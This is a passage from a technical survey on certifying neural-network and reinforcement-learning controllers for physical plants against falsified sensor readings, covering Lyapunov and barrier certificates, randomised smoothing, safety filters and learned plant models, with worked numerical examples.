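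This faster method certifies a smaller region. On a model of a Segway with three state variables, where each of 11 physical constants could be wrong by up to 2%, it took 150 seconds. A rival method, which samples the edge of the region, took 2,758 seconds but certified a region with about 100 times the volume, or nearly five times the width in each direction. If a disturbance pushes the plant outside the smaller region, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the controller would recover. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect their region is smaller because they fixed its shape before training, whereas the rival method could adjust it.

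### Networks with limited steepness

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) build the steepness limit into the networks for both V and the controller. The disturbance is a force on the plant, and it does the most harm when it pushes in the direction that raises V fastest. They add this worst-case effect to the undisturbed rate of change of V and require the total to be negative everywhere except in a small ball around the setpoint. The plant then ends up near the setpoint and stays there, although the disturbance may keep it from settling exactly.

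The built-in limit also restricts how sharply V can curve, which makes verification faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a function equals 1 at the centre of a cell. Using only the bound that its slope never exceeds 5, the verifier can prove that the function is positive up to 0.2 from the centre. If it can instead use the facts that the slope is zero at the centre and changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, it can prove this up to 0.63 from the centre. Each cell can then be about three times as wide, so with eight variables the verifier needs about 10,000 times fewer cells.

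The next table shows the disturbances and how long a graphics processor took to prove that V decreases for the smallest networks tested. The other checks took seconds at most.

| System | States | Disturbance covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Torque of 0.1 N m, plus friction | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | Turning rate of 0.1 per second | 1.9 s |
| Abstract third-order system | 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 s |
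| Cart-pole | 4 | Friction (coefficient 0.001) | 13 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Sideways acceleration of 0.003 m/s² | 8 minutes |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | Vertical force of 0.025 N | 9.5 hours |

Going from six to eight state variables multiplied the time by almost 70. Wei and colleagues say that scaling to large networked systems remains an open problem. The general-purpose verifier that Li and colleagues describe completed this proof only for the pendulum and stopped with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems.

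The certificates did not make the controllers noticeably worse. Compared with a standard linear controller, the certified cart-pole controller used 25% more control effort but settled in 3.3 seconds instead of 5.6. The certified robot-arm controller used less effort and took slightly longer to settle. The size of the certified region varied much more. It covered 72% of the states considered for the pendulum but only 5.4% for the cart-pole, where the linear controller's certified region covered 0.2%.

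### Textbook systems and industrial equipment

Of these examples, the SCARA arm is the closest to industrial equipment, since factories use such arms for assembly. Its certificate covers a disturbance equal to the weight of about 2.5 grams, while the last link of the simulated arm weighs 500 grams. An arm that picks up parts would exceed that limit in normal work, unless the model included the weight of each part. The pendulum, cart-pole and third-order system are textbook problems, and most of the others are simplified vehicles.

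Another approach, described by Zenati and Aouf (2026) in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, bounds how far a plant with a neural controller can stray from a reference model of the closed loop. This could suit plants that already have a proven conventional controller, whose closed loop could serve as the reference, although the paper's two examples are a single-link robot arm and a lander descending through an atmosphere. The limit on the deviation is proportional to a measure that includes the disturbance's total energy over time. A constant false reading adds energy for as long as it lasts, so the guaranteed limit keeps rising, whereas the scalar plant's limit of 0.12 holds however long the attack continues.

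## What can be guaranteed for controllers trained by reinforcement learning?

The proofs in the previous section start from the plant's equations. Engineers often turn to reinforcement learning because they lack accurate equations, or because the problem is too large for methods that use them. The controller, usually called an agent, tries actions in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each one. For a battery, the reward might be the money saved in that hour. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Many methods train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q. An attacker with a copy of the network can use the same estimates to find false readings that lead the agent to take the worst action.

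### False observations and true states

In the standard model of such attacks, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out, each step goes as follows:

1. The plant is in state s.
2. The attacker picks a false state ν(s) from an allowed set B(s), such as all readings within 0.1 of the true ones.
3. The agent sees only ν(s) and chooses its action accordingly.
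4. The plant responds to that action from its true state s.

Without an attacker, some policy is best in every state, and it doesn't need to act randomly. With an attacker, there may be no policy that is best in every state, and acting randomly may work better. Suppose a tank's level is either high or low, the right action is to drain it when high and fill it when low, and the attacker can report either level to the controller. The table shows the chance of taking the right action under the worst attack.

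| Policy | Level high | Level low |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reading | 0 | 0 |
| Always drain | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Choosing by coin toss works better than following the reading, and no policy is best in both states. Zhang and colleagues use a similar example to prove the general result. A designer therefore has to decide which states matter most.

They also prove that the worst attacker can reduce the agent's total reward by at most a constant times the largest change that a false observation can cause in the agent's action probabilities. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each step counts 1% less than the one before, the constant is 19,802, although the total reward can't vary by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if false observations shift the action probabilities by about 1% or less. Its main use is in training, where a penalty on such shifts made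 agents more robust in simulated games and robot tasks.

### Grids, buildings and process control under attack

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained an agent to keep voltages within 5% of the standard value on a 123-bus distribution grid. The agent sets solar inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries every hour. The attacker knows the network and can change each voltage reading by up to 0.1, presumably as a fraction of the standard voltage. One attack computes its changes in a single step, and a stronger one refines them over 20 steps. The table counts voltage violations over 50 simulated days.

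| Agent | Honest readings | Single-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained on the single-step attack | not given | 0 | 257 |
| Trained on the 20-step attack | not given | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial training clearly helped, but the ordinary agent was a weak baseline, with 650 violations even without an attack. The other two agents earned slightly more reward even on unaltered readings, so part of the gain may come from better training. The attack would also probably trigger a simple limit alarm, because a change of 0.1 turns a normal voltage reading of 1.00 into 0.90 or 1.10, well outside the permitted range.

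*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tests attacks on an agent that controls a building's battery. With the agent, the building normally used 0.88 times as much electricity as one with no controller. Attacks that changed about 99% of the agent's actions raised this ratio only to between 0.91 and 0.93, because most actions changed to similar ones, such as charging slightly faster. Forcing the worst possible action every time raised it to 3.27, but this required obvious changes to the agent's inputs, including shifts of several degrees in the temperature readings.

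The paper's own attack tries to make the agent discharge when it would otherwise charge, and vice versa. When the changes to the readings were small enough to pass a statistical comparison with the true ones, consumption rose by nearly 10% for an agent that could choose any charging rate and by about 3% for one restricted to 20 levels. The restriction barely reduced the agent's performance without an attack. The false readings varied more from hour to hour than real ones, so a detector that checks hourly changes might catch the attack.

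Broda-Milian and colleagues also tried the defence from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which alternates between training an attacker and training the agent against it. This reduced the losses from every attack. But the agent performed worse on unaltered readings, and under the weaker attacks it still used more electricity than the ordinary agent.

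The observation model doesn't cover attacks that change the plant but leave the readings true. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an attacker to disconnect power lines, at most one every 50 five-minute steps, while competition-winning agents ran a simulated grid. One winner normally avoided a blackout for an average of 738 of the 864 steps, but for only 46 under attack. After training against that attacker, it lasted all 864 steps in normal operation, but under attack the grid still blacked out after 333 steps, or about 28 hours. Training on random disconnections did not help against the learned attacker.

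Researchers have studied altered commands less. In Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues' *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (2020), the attacker changes the engine commands of a simulated lunar lander. The attack lowered the average score from 2.21 to 0.74, and a score below 1 means that the craft crashed or flew away. An agent trained under attack scored 2.39 when attacked and 2.21 when not attacked.

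In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) let an agent retune a conventional process controller while it runs. They tested drifting, noisy and frozen readings on a simulated process with one state variable. The most resilient agents were rewarded for decreasing an energy-like function of the error. This function resembles a Lyapunov function, but they do not prove that it decreases at every step, and they leave stability guarantees to future work. One of their resilience scores, which compares the error after an attack with the error before it, is also questionable because a controller that returns exactly to its earlier performance scores zero.

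### Proving that an action stays the same

No test of this kind rules out a better attack. The most direct guarantee is that a false reading can't change the controller's action. Suppose a battery controller receives a price of 0.50 and a verifier proves that the controller would choose "charge" at any price from 0.45 to 0.55. If the attacker can shift the price by at most 0.05, the true price lies in that range, so the controller would have charged anyway. The operator can run this check without knowing the true price because it starts from the received price.

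If the check succeeds at every step, the run is exactly as good and as safe as it would have been without the attack, but one failure removes the guarantee for the rest of the run. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) illustrates why this is too strict with the video game Pong, where the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is far away. The building battery is a practical example, since attacks changed nearly all its actions but had little effect on consumption. A continuous action, such as a valve position, nearly always changes slightly under attack, so this kind of guarantee suits agents that choose from a short list of actions.

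### A floor under the total reward

Kumar and colleagues instead guarantee the reward of the whole run. Their method, a form of randomised smoothing, adds random noise to every reading before the policy receives it, which makes a slightly false reading harder to distinguish from a true one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a run succeeds with probability 0.9 when there is no attack. The added noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 0.2, and the attacker raises one reading by B = 0.1.

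1. Without the attack, the noisy reading follows a bell curve centred on the true value. The attack moves the whole curve 0.1 to the right.
2. The defender knows only that 90% of the original curve leads to success. In the worst case, success requires a low reading, so all the failures lie to the right, where the attack pushes.
3. The lowest 90% of a bell curve ends 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. The attack moves the centre 0.1/0.2, or 0.5 standard deviations, towards that limit, which leaves 0.78.
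4. About 78% of a bell curve lies below 0.78 standard deviations above its centre. The run therefore still succeeds with a probability of at least 0.78.

If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, the general formula for a success probability p is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

If a successful run earns 100 and a failed one earns 0, the average reward is at least 78. For graded rewards, the same calculation applies to the chance of exceeding each reward level.

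In a longer run, the attacker can watch how the agent reacts to the noise and adjust later changes. Kumar and colleagues proved that the formula still holds, because in the worst case an adaptive attacker does no more damage than one who uses the entire budget on the first reading. The budget B is now the square root of the sum of the squared changes over every sensor and every step of the run. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift one hourly reading by 0.1, every hourly reading for a day by 0.02, or every hourly reading for a year by about 0.001. By contrast, the invariant set for the scalar plant in the previous section covers a shift of 0.1 at every step, with no time limit.

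More noise strengthens the guarantee but worsens the agent's performance. In the example, doubling σ to 0.4 would raise the floor to 85%, but only if the agent still succeeded in 90% of unattacked runs. This success rate has to be estimated from many simulated runs, so the floor holds only with a stated confidence and only if the simulator matches the plant.

The method needs no equations for the plant and works with any policy. Kumar and colleagues tested it on two video games and two textbook control problems. In Pong and cart-pole, the proven lower bound on the smoothed agent's reward was higher than the average reward an undefended agent earned under attack.

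*CROP* (2021) also applies smoothing to individual actions. Averaged over noise, the Q-values change only gradually with the reading, so a small change in the reading can't close a large gap between the best action and the second best. If their smoothed values are 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, the best action can't change until the reading has moved by (0.2/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)), or about 0.06. *CROP* also gives lower bounds on percentiles of the total reward, such as the median, which depend less on a few extreme runs than the average does.

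### Floors for risk-averse operators

An average treats a steady reward of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 as equally good. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, prove floors for a measure that prefers the steady reward. For a total reward X, it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)] ≈ E[X] + (β/2) Var[X]

where E is the average and Var the variance. With a negative β, variation counts against the policy, and the more negative β is, the more it counts.

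If an attack's changes to the readings add up to at most ε, the proof shows that the attack can move at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 of the probability from some outcomes to others, where σ is the noise level. The table applies this formula to the noise levels in the three experiments.

| Task | Noise σ | Share for ε = 0.1 | Share for ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.05 | 68% | nearly 100% |
| CartPole | 0.2 | 20% | 79% |
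| Machine replacement | 0.5 | 8% | 38% |

With the noise used for Lunar Lander, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker replace almost every outcome with a worse one, so the guaranteed minimum is close to the worst possible result. The formula is simpler than the one from Kumar and colleagues but gives a weaker guarantee. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.2 and a budget of 0.1, it guarantees success in 70% of runs, while theirs guarantees 78%.

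Li, Panda and Xiang then trained agents with different values of β and computed each agent's floor with 99% confidence. In Lunar Lander, the floors rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8, even when the researchers judged the agents by the plain average. The gain over ordinary training was largest for large perturbations, although the researchers plot the floors without listing their values.

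The machine replacement problem suggests why caution helps. A machine's wear is measured from 0 to 10, early maintenance costs 2, and waiting until the machine fails costs 5. Risk-averse agents repair it at a lower level of wear, so a reading that is slightly too low is less likely to delay the repair until the machine has failed. Agents that are too cautious spend so much on early repairs that their guaranteed minimum reward falls.

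The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. This assumption is probably less restrictive than it appears, because the theorem from Kumar and colleagues gives the same limit when an attacker spreads the budget over many steps.

### A high floor and a rare disaster

A high reward floor can obscure the events that matter most in a plant. Suppose a reactor controller receives a reward of 100 for a normal day and 0 for a day on which the pressure exceeds its limit. Without an attack, 99.9% of days are normal. If the attacker's daily budget is half of σ, the smoothing formula guarantees that at least Φ(3.09 − 0.5), or 99.5%, of days remain normal. The average reward is therefore at least 99.5 out of 100, but overpressure could still occur on up to 0.48% of days, or nearly twice a year.

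The risk-averse measure lowers the floor only from 0.995 to 0.993, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and β = −0.6. A much larger penalty for overpressure would make the danger show in the floor, but the result would depend on a number the designer has to invent.

The voltage controller has a similar problem. Chung and Zhang's 20-step attack caused almost twice as many violations as the single-step attack, but it reduced the agent's average reward less, from −7.1 to −20.0 compared with −23.3 under the single-step attack.

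Smoothing can also bound the probability of an unsafe state, if "success" means that the pressure never exceeds its limit. But simulation can't show that this probability is zero. To show with 95% confidence that at most one attacked day in a million is unsafe, under the same attack budget, an engineer would need about 40 million simulated days without a failure.

Proving that the plant never enters an unsafe state requires an invariant set or a barrier function, and therefore a model of the plant. Such proofs apply to any network, including one trained by reinforcement learning, but the network may be too large to verify.

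### Safety filters

A safety filter, also called a shield, checks each action the agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones, so the proof only has to cover the filter, not the network.

Take the scalar plant from the previous section, x⁺ = 1.1x + u, and suppose that it is safe while |x| is at most 0.5. At x = 0.4, the agent proposes u = 0.2, which would take the plant to 0.64. The filter can respond in two ways:

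- It can hand over to a fallback controller with a proof of its own. The controller u = −0.6x would choose −0.24 and bring the plant to 0.20.
- It can project the proposal onto the safe actions, which means choosing the closest one. The largest safe action is 0.06, which takes the plant to exactly 0.50.

Projection interferes less with the agent but lets the plant run up to its limit. Either way, a safe action must exist at every state the filter allows, so the filter must keep the plant within a set of states where some available action can always keep it in that set. If the filter receives the true state and the plant model is correct, the plant stays safe whatever the agent proposes, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. Schott and colleagues note that such methods suit well-controlled environments, where engineers can measure the uncertainties and write down the constraints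 in advance.

Where engineers can't do this, they can train the filter too. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), Xiong, Zhu and colleagues trained one network to recognise states that lead to a safety violation and another to take over in those states. In tests on 20 controllers for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft, this shield prevented 82.6% to 100% of the violations, depending on the controller. Neither network has been proven correct, so the evidence for robustness comes only from these tests. The attacks changed the system's true state, as a gust of wind would, and the shield always read that state correctly.

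### When the filter reads the same false sensors

Suppose the scalar plant is at 0.5 and an attacker lowers the reading to 0.4. The filter calculates that u = 0.06 is safe, and the plant moves to 0.61. The filter has applied its rule correctly but to the wrong state, and a fallback controller that uses the same sensor has the same problem.

If the attacker can shift the reading by at most 0.1, a safety margin solves the problem. The filter's prediction is wrong by at most 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11, so the filter should allow only actions whose predicted state is within 0.39. The true state then stays within 0.5, provided the actuator is strong enough. The margin leaves the agent fewer actions to choose from.

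No margin is enough if the attacker can replace the reading completely. With the reading frozen at zero, the original filter accepts u = 0.5 at every step, and a plant that starts at zero moves to 0.5, 1.05 and 1.66.

In the first example, a filter with its own sensor, which the attacker could not access, would have measured the true value of 0.5 and allowed nothing above u = −0.05. The filter's position in the loop also matters. If it runs on the controller and the attacker can alter messages on the way to the valve, the filter may approve −0.05 while the valve receives 0.5.

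## What does a proof cover when the plant model is itself learned?

A stability proof or a safety filter needs a model that predicts the plant's next state and an estimate of its present state. A physics-informed network can supply either. Li and colleagues' verifier accepts a neural network in place of the plant's equations and checks whether V decreases along the motion the network predicts. The certificate then describes the network's behaviour and applies to the real plant only if the proof allows for the difference between the network and the plant.

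### One margin for every error

Let d be the difference between the scalar plant's true next state and the model's prediction. With a gain of 0.6 and a reading that is off by δ, the closed loop becomes

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.6(x + δ) + d = 0.5x − 0.6δ + d

Suppose the plant must stay within |x| ≤ 0.2. From the edge of that range the controller brings it back to 0.1, so the two errors together can add at most another 0.1:

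0.6|δ| + |d| ≤ 0.1

| Largest model error | Largest sensor error the proof can cover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.04 | 0.100 |
| 0.08 | 0.033 |
| 0.10 | 0 |

A model error of 0.1 uses up the whole margin, so the proof covers no attack on the sensor. In this plant, raising the gain to 1.1 would help if the actuator is strong enough. The condition becomes 1.1|δ| + |d| ≤ 0.2, so a model error of 0.1 still leaves room for false readings of up to 0.09.

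Many controllers act on an estimate instead of a raw reading. Suppose the estimate is off by at most e when the readings haven't been falsified, and a falsification of size a adds at most Ka to that error. The condition is then 0.6(e + Ka) + |d| ≤ 0.1. With e = 0.02 and d = 0.04, Ka can be at most 0.08.

| Amplification K | Largest falsification the proof can cover |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
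| 9.64 | 0.008 |

Huang and colleagues measured the values 0.30 and 9.64 on the heat equation, the first for StablePDENet and the second for a network trained on the physics loss alone. Training can therefore let a certificate cover larger attacks by reducing K, e and d. But the proof needs upper limits on all three, and Huang and colleagues measured K only on sampled attacks. An estimator that barely reacts to false readings may also be slow to follow real changes, which raises e.

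### Why a low test error can't replace d

The limit on d has to hold in every state the plant could reach under attack, and test data rarely include those states. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's error is negligible except when x lies between 0.10 and 0.12, where it is 0.15. In normal operation the plant stays close to its setpoint, so the model's error is negligible in every test. An attacker who lowers the reading by 0.1 moves the plant from 0 to 0.06, then to 0.09 and 0.105. At the next step the plant jumps to 0.26, well outside the safe range.

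Building physical structure into the model doesn't supply the limit either. In *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) describe networks that cannot create energy, whatever their weights, but point out that such a model may lack a stable resting point where the real plant has one.

Other designs they describe force the model itself to be stable. That is reasonable for a stable plant, but a model of the scalar plant built this way might learn a growth factor of 0.99 instead of 1.1. A controller with a gain of 0.05 would then look safe because x shrinks by 6% at every step in the model, even though it would grow by 5% at every step in the real plant.

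### Proving a limit on the model error

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, learned a plant model, a controller and a Lyapunov function, and derived a condition under which the proof carries over to the real plant:

1. Train a network to predict the plant's rate of change from samples of states and actions.
2. Record α, the largest error on any known sample.
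3. Allow for the gaps between samples. If every state and action lies within a distance h of a sample, the error anywhere is at most K_f·h + α + K_φ·h, where K_f and K_φ limit how steeply the true plant and the network vary.
4. Multiply this by M, the steepest slope of V, to find how much the model error could slow the fall of V.
5. Have a verifier prove that V falls on the learned model at a rate of more than β, where β exceeds that amount.

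For a wheeled vehicle that follows a path, K_f is below 45, K_φ is 108, h is 0.0001 and α is 0.007, so the model error is at most 0.0223. Less than a third of this bound is error measured at the samples, and the rest allows for the gaps between them. Multiplying the bound by M = 4.43 gives 0.099, just under the β of 0.1. This leaves almost no margin for false readings, although the verifier might have been able to prove a larger β.

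A small spacing h requires many samples. A regular grid that leaves no point more than 0.0001 from a sample needs about 50 million samples for a unit square and 650 billion for a unit cube. The vehicle problem has three dimensions (two states and a steering input), so its h is probably an estimate rather than a distance that the samples guarantee. For an oscillator with two states and no input, Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples, which even on a perfect grid would leave some points 0.0007 from the nearest sample.

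The method also requires the plant's linear approximation near the setpoint and K_f, a limit on the steepness of the plant's dynamics, even though it assumes the plant's equations are unknown. Engineers may be able to justify both from physical knowledge, but a wrong K_f invalidates the proof.

An engineer who knows which terms the equations can contain needs far less data. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a list of possible terms that includes every true one, and recovers the plant's behaviour from a single recorded run. If the list is x and x³, then x⁺ = ax + bx³. A run that goes from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.3216 gives two equations, whose only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, so the model error is zero everywhere.

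But this requires exact data. If an attacker raises the last reading by 0.01, the solution becomes a = 0.526 and b = 0.074, which still fits the recorded run perfectly. From x = 2, the model now predicts 1.64 instead of 1.80. Wooding and colleagues assume noise-free data and mention earlier results that would allow an extension to noisy data, but random noise is a milder problem than a reading chosen by an attacker.

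Their barrier condition is also looser than the usual one. The sign is reversed here, so lower values are safer, and the barrier starts at or below zero. Its value may rise by at most ε in one step, but after any k steps it must be no higher than it was before them. Its value in every unsafe state must be above (k − 1)ε, so the temporary rise never reaches that level.

When a network solves a known equation, a residual-based error bound can supply part of d. The bound that Hillebrecht and Unger derived doesn't require the surrogate to be a PINN. The rest of d is the difference between the equation and the plant, which only measurements can bound.

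### Statistical limits

Without a proved limit, an engineer can set d from held-out data. If 990 of 1,000 test errors are below 0.04, the next error has about a 99% chance of being below 0.04, provided it arises under the same conditions.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) uses this kind of statement to bound the error in a learned disturbance term, which represents everything the plant's equations leave out. If two successive predictions are both within q of the true state with probability p, the disturbance error is at most L/2 + (L_h + 2)q with probability at least p. L_h limits how steeply the learned term varies with the state, and L limits how fast its error changes over time. Even if the predictions are perfect, the bound is still L/2, because the disturbance can vary between samples.

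A probability of 99% is weak protection for a loop that runs continuously. With one step a minute, the model error would exceed the limit about 14 times a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that the error stays within the limit for 100 steps in a row is only 37%. An attacker can also steer the plant into states unlike the test data, as in the example of the jump to 0.26, where the 99% no longer applies.

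### States that the model leaves out

Some learned models predict only a compressed description of the plant. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system in which such a model makes no errors while the plant becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and the compressed description keeps only x₁. The other variable, which could represent a hot spot that no thermometer covers, grows by itself and never influences x₁, but is dangerous when large. Whether x₂ starts at zero or slightly above zero, x₁ and the control actions are the same, so a monitor that receives only those cannot distinguish the two cases.

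Mootz and colleagues prove that if the hidden part of the state settles by itself, a safety margin of Lγ/α + D is enough, as long as the barrier function still meets its condition once the margin is included. Here γ is the largest model error, L is the steepness of the barrier function, and α is the constant in the barrier condition. D is the largest difference in safety between states that share the same compressed description. With invented values of L = 2, γ = 0.05, α = 0.5 and D = 0.1, a margin of 0.3 is enough, and the 0.1 from D would remain even if the model made no prediction errors. In tests with a cart-pole, D indicated which compressed descriptions gave a useful guarantee, but the model error did not.

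### Finding a Lyapunov function by solving an equation

Physics-informed training can also help to find the certificate. The usual Lyapunov conditions are inequalities, and a function that satisfies them near the setpoint may certify only a small part of the region from which the plant recovers. Zubov's equation describes the whole region:

∇W(x)·f(x) = −c·ω(x)·(1 − W(x))

Here f(x) is the plant's rate of change, c is a positive constant, and ω is zero at the setpoint and positive elsewhere. The solution W is zero at the setpoint and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the region.

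*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the plant x′ = −x + x³. Its state returns to zero from any start between −1 and 1, and grows without bound from any start beyond those points. With c = 2 and ω = x², the solution is W = x², which reaches 1 at x = ±1. Substituting it makes the left side 2x(−x + x³), which equals the right side, −2x²(1 − x²).

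For complicated plants, Liu and colleagues train a PINN on the residual of Zubov's equation. The constant function W = 1 also satisfies the equation, so the loss must include the condition W(0) = 0. It can include values computed from simulated runs as well.

Penalising violations at sampled states does not by itself produce a certificate, as *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) notes. Liu and colleagues therefore give the trained network to a separate verifier, which has to prove two statements:

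- Wherever W is between c₁ and c₂, it falls at no less than a fixed rate.
- Wherever W is at most c₁, the plant is inside a small region that an ordinary quadratic Lyapunov function has already certified.

If the set W ≤ c₂ doesn't touch the edge of the box under study, the plant recovers from every state in the set. With a perfect network, c₂ could be almost 1. The table shows how much of the true region the verified set covers, compared with a standard method that uses polynomials.

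| System | PINN | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, mild | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Van der Pol oscillator, stiff | 85.1% | 70.9% |
| Two-machine power system | 82.5% | 18.5% |

For the power system, c₂ was 0.742. Training took 8 minutes on a laptop, and verification took 56 minutes. A system of ten linked oscillators, with 20 state variables, took about 8 hours to train and 13 to verify, even though Liu and colleagues trained a separate small neural network for each oscillator. On another system, with ten variables, the PINN's verified region was smaller than the quadratic function's.

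These examples use known equations and no attacker. Training and verification use the same equations, so a wrong constant affects both. In the power system, a rotor at rest recovers from a forward displacement of up to 1.05 radians if its normal operating angle is π/3 (1.05) radians. If the operating angle is really 1.2 radians, the limit falls to 0.74. A displacement of 0.9 radians would then cause a loss of synchronism, even though a valid proof based on the documented angle could include it in the region of recovery.

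Meng and Liu (2025), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation*, extend the method by adding a condition at the edge of the safe region, so that one verified network certifies both stability and safety. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) also trains the controller, and reports regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from competing methods. In a system with six variables, a region with 150,000 times the volume would be about seven times as wide in each direction.

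Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu (2026), in *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains*, estimate the states from which some permitted series of actions could stabilize the plant, which is useful when actuators are weak. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, compute the loss over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero is itself a proof and no separate verification step is needed.

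Disturbances make Zubov's equation harder to solve. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) alternates between finding the worst disturbance for the current network and retraining the network against it. The evidence comes from simulations, and the method assumes that no disturbance can move the plant once it is exactly at the setpoint. That assumption excludes most false readings. At x = 0, for example, the scalar plant's controller responds to a false reading δ with an action of −0.6δ, which pushes the plant away from the setpoint. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) adds formal verification, but for random disturbances rather than ones an attacker times to do the most damage.

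### Observers with stability proofs

An observer estimates the state by running a model alongside the plant and correcting it whenever the predicted and actual readings differ. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a neural network computes the correction. The Lyapunov function measures the estimation error instead of the plant's distance from its setpoint, so the proof is about how the estimate converges towards the true state. The observer also estimates a disturbance that represents everything the linear part of the model leaves out.

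The stability condition is a matrix inequality that grows with the network. A standard solver handled 9 neurons but failed with 128 and 576. The researchers therefore trained the network on sampled estimation errors, then adjusted it until the matrix inequality held. For 576 neurons on a model of the X-29 aircraft, this took 895 seconds and gave a slightly lower final error than imposing the inequality from the start, which took 2,210 seconds. Training on samples alone took 100 seconds, but the error was almost five times as large and the observer had no certificate. In a simulated drone landing, adding the certified observer to a conventional controller cut the tracking error from 2.20 to 0.15 metres.

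The proof assumes that the linear part of the model is known, that the disturbance changes at a limited rate, and that the readings are true. Under attack, an accurate observer may follow the false readings. Suppose the level reading in the water tank described earlier falls by 2 mm a minute while the true level is steady. The readings are consistent with a leak that no flow meter measures, so the observer can estimate one, and a controller that compensates for it will overfill the tank.

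The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes a method that starts from a known upper limit on the estimation error, which is the e in the error budget. An observer proof could supply that limit for genuine readings, but part of the margin would still have to be reserved for falsified ones.

### Tests of both defences together

A search of preprints found no experiment in which a physics-informed estimator or plant model fed a certified controller while an attacker falsified the sensor readings. Falas and colleagues tested their estimator without a controller. The i-SDT water twin combines a physics-informed detector with a cautious but uncertified planner. The Lyapunov functions trained on Zubov's equation are certified but have not been tested against an attacker who controls the sensors.

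The closest work, Andersson and Dán's *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), combines alerts from anomaly detectors to infer, while the plant runs, which sensors an attacker has compromised, and then disables them. When several explanations for the alerts remain, the controller chooses actions whose effects would differ between them. On an inverted pendulum, this worked much better than methods that discount outliers or rely on predictions, especially in long attacks.

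*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) addresses control of linear plants during an attack. In principle, a controller that doesn't know which sensor is false can choose actions that are safe for every state the readings allow. Suppose one sensor on a scalar plant reads 0.4, another reads −0.4, and the plant is safe between −0.5 and 0.5. With no control action, the two possible states grow by 10% per step, to ±0.44 and then ±0.484, which is still safe. At the third step both would pass the limit, and no single action would keep both safe. The controller therefore has two steps to identify the false sensor.

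## Where do the guarantees stop in a working plant?

A certificate against false readings applies only if the attacker can shift them by no more than a fixed amount. The earlier scalar plant, x⁺ = 1.1x + u with a gain of 0.6, is assumed to be safe while |x| is at most 0.2. The proof shows that |x| stays within 0.12 if no reading is off by more than 0.1. An attacker who fully controls the sensor can exceed that error limit, and the proof does not cover this case.

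### Attacks outside the bound

Suppose the plant is at 0.1 and the attacker freezes the sensor at zero. The controller takes no corrective action, so the deviation grows by 10% at every step, reaching 0.195 after seven steps and 0.214 after eight. The error in the sensor reading starts at exactly 0.1, which is within the bound, and exceeds the bound one step later.

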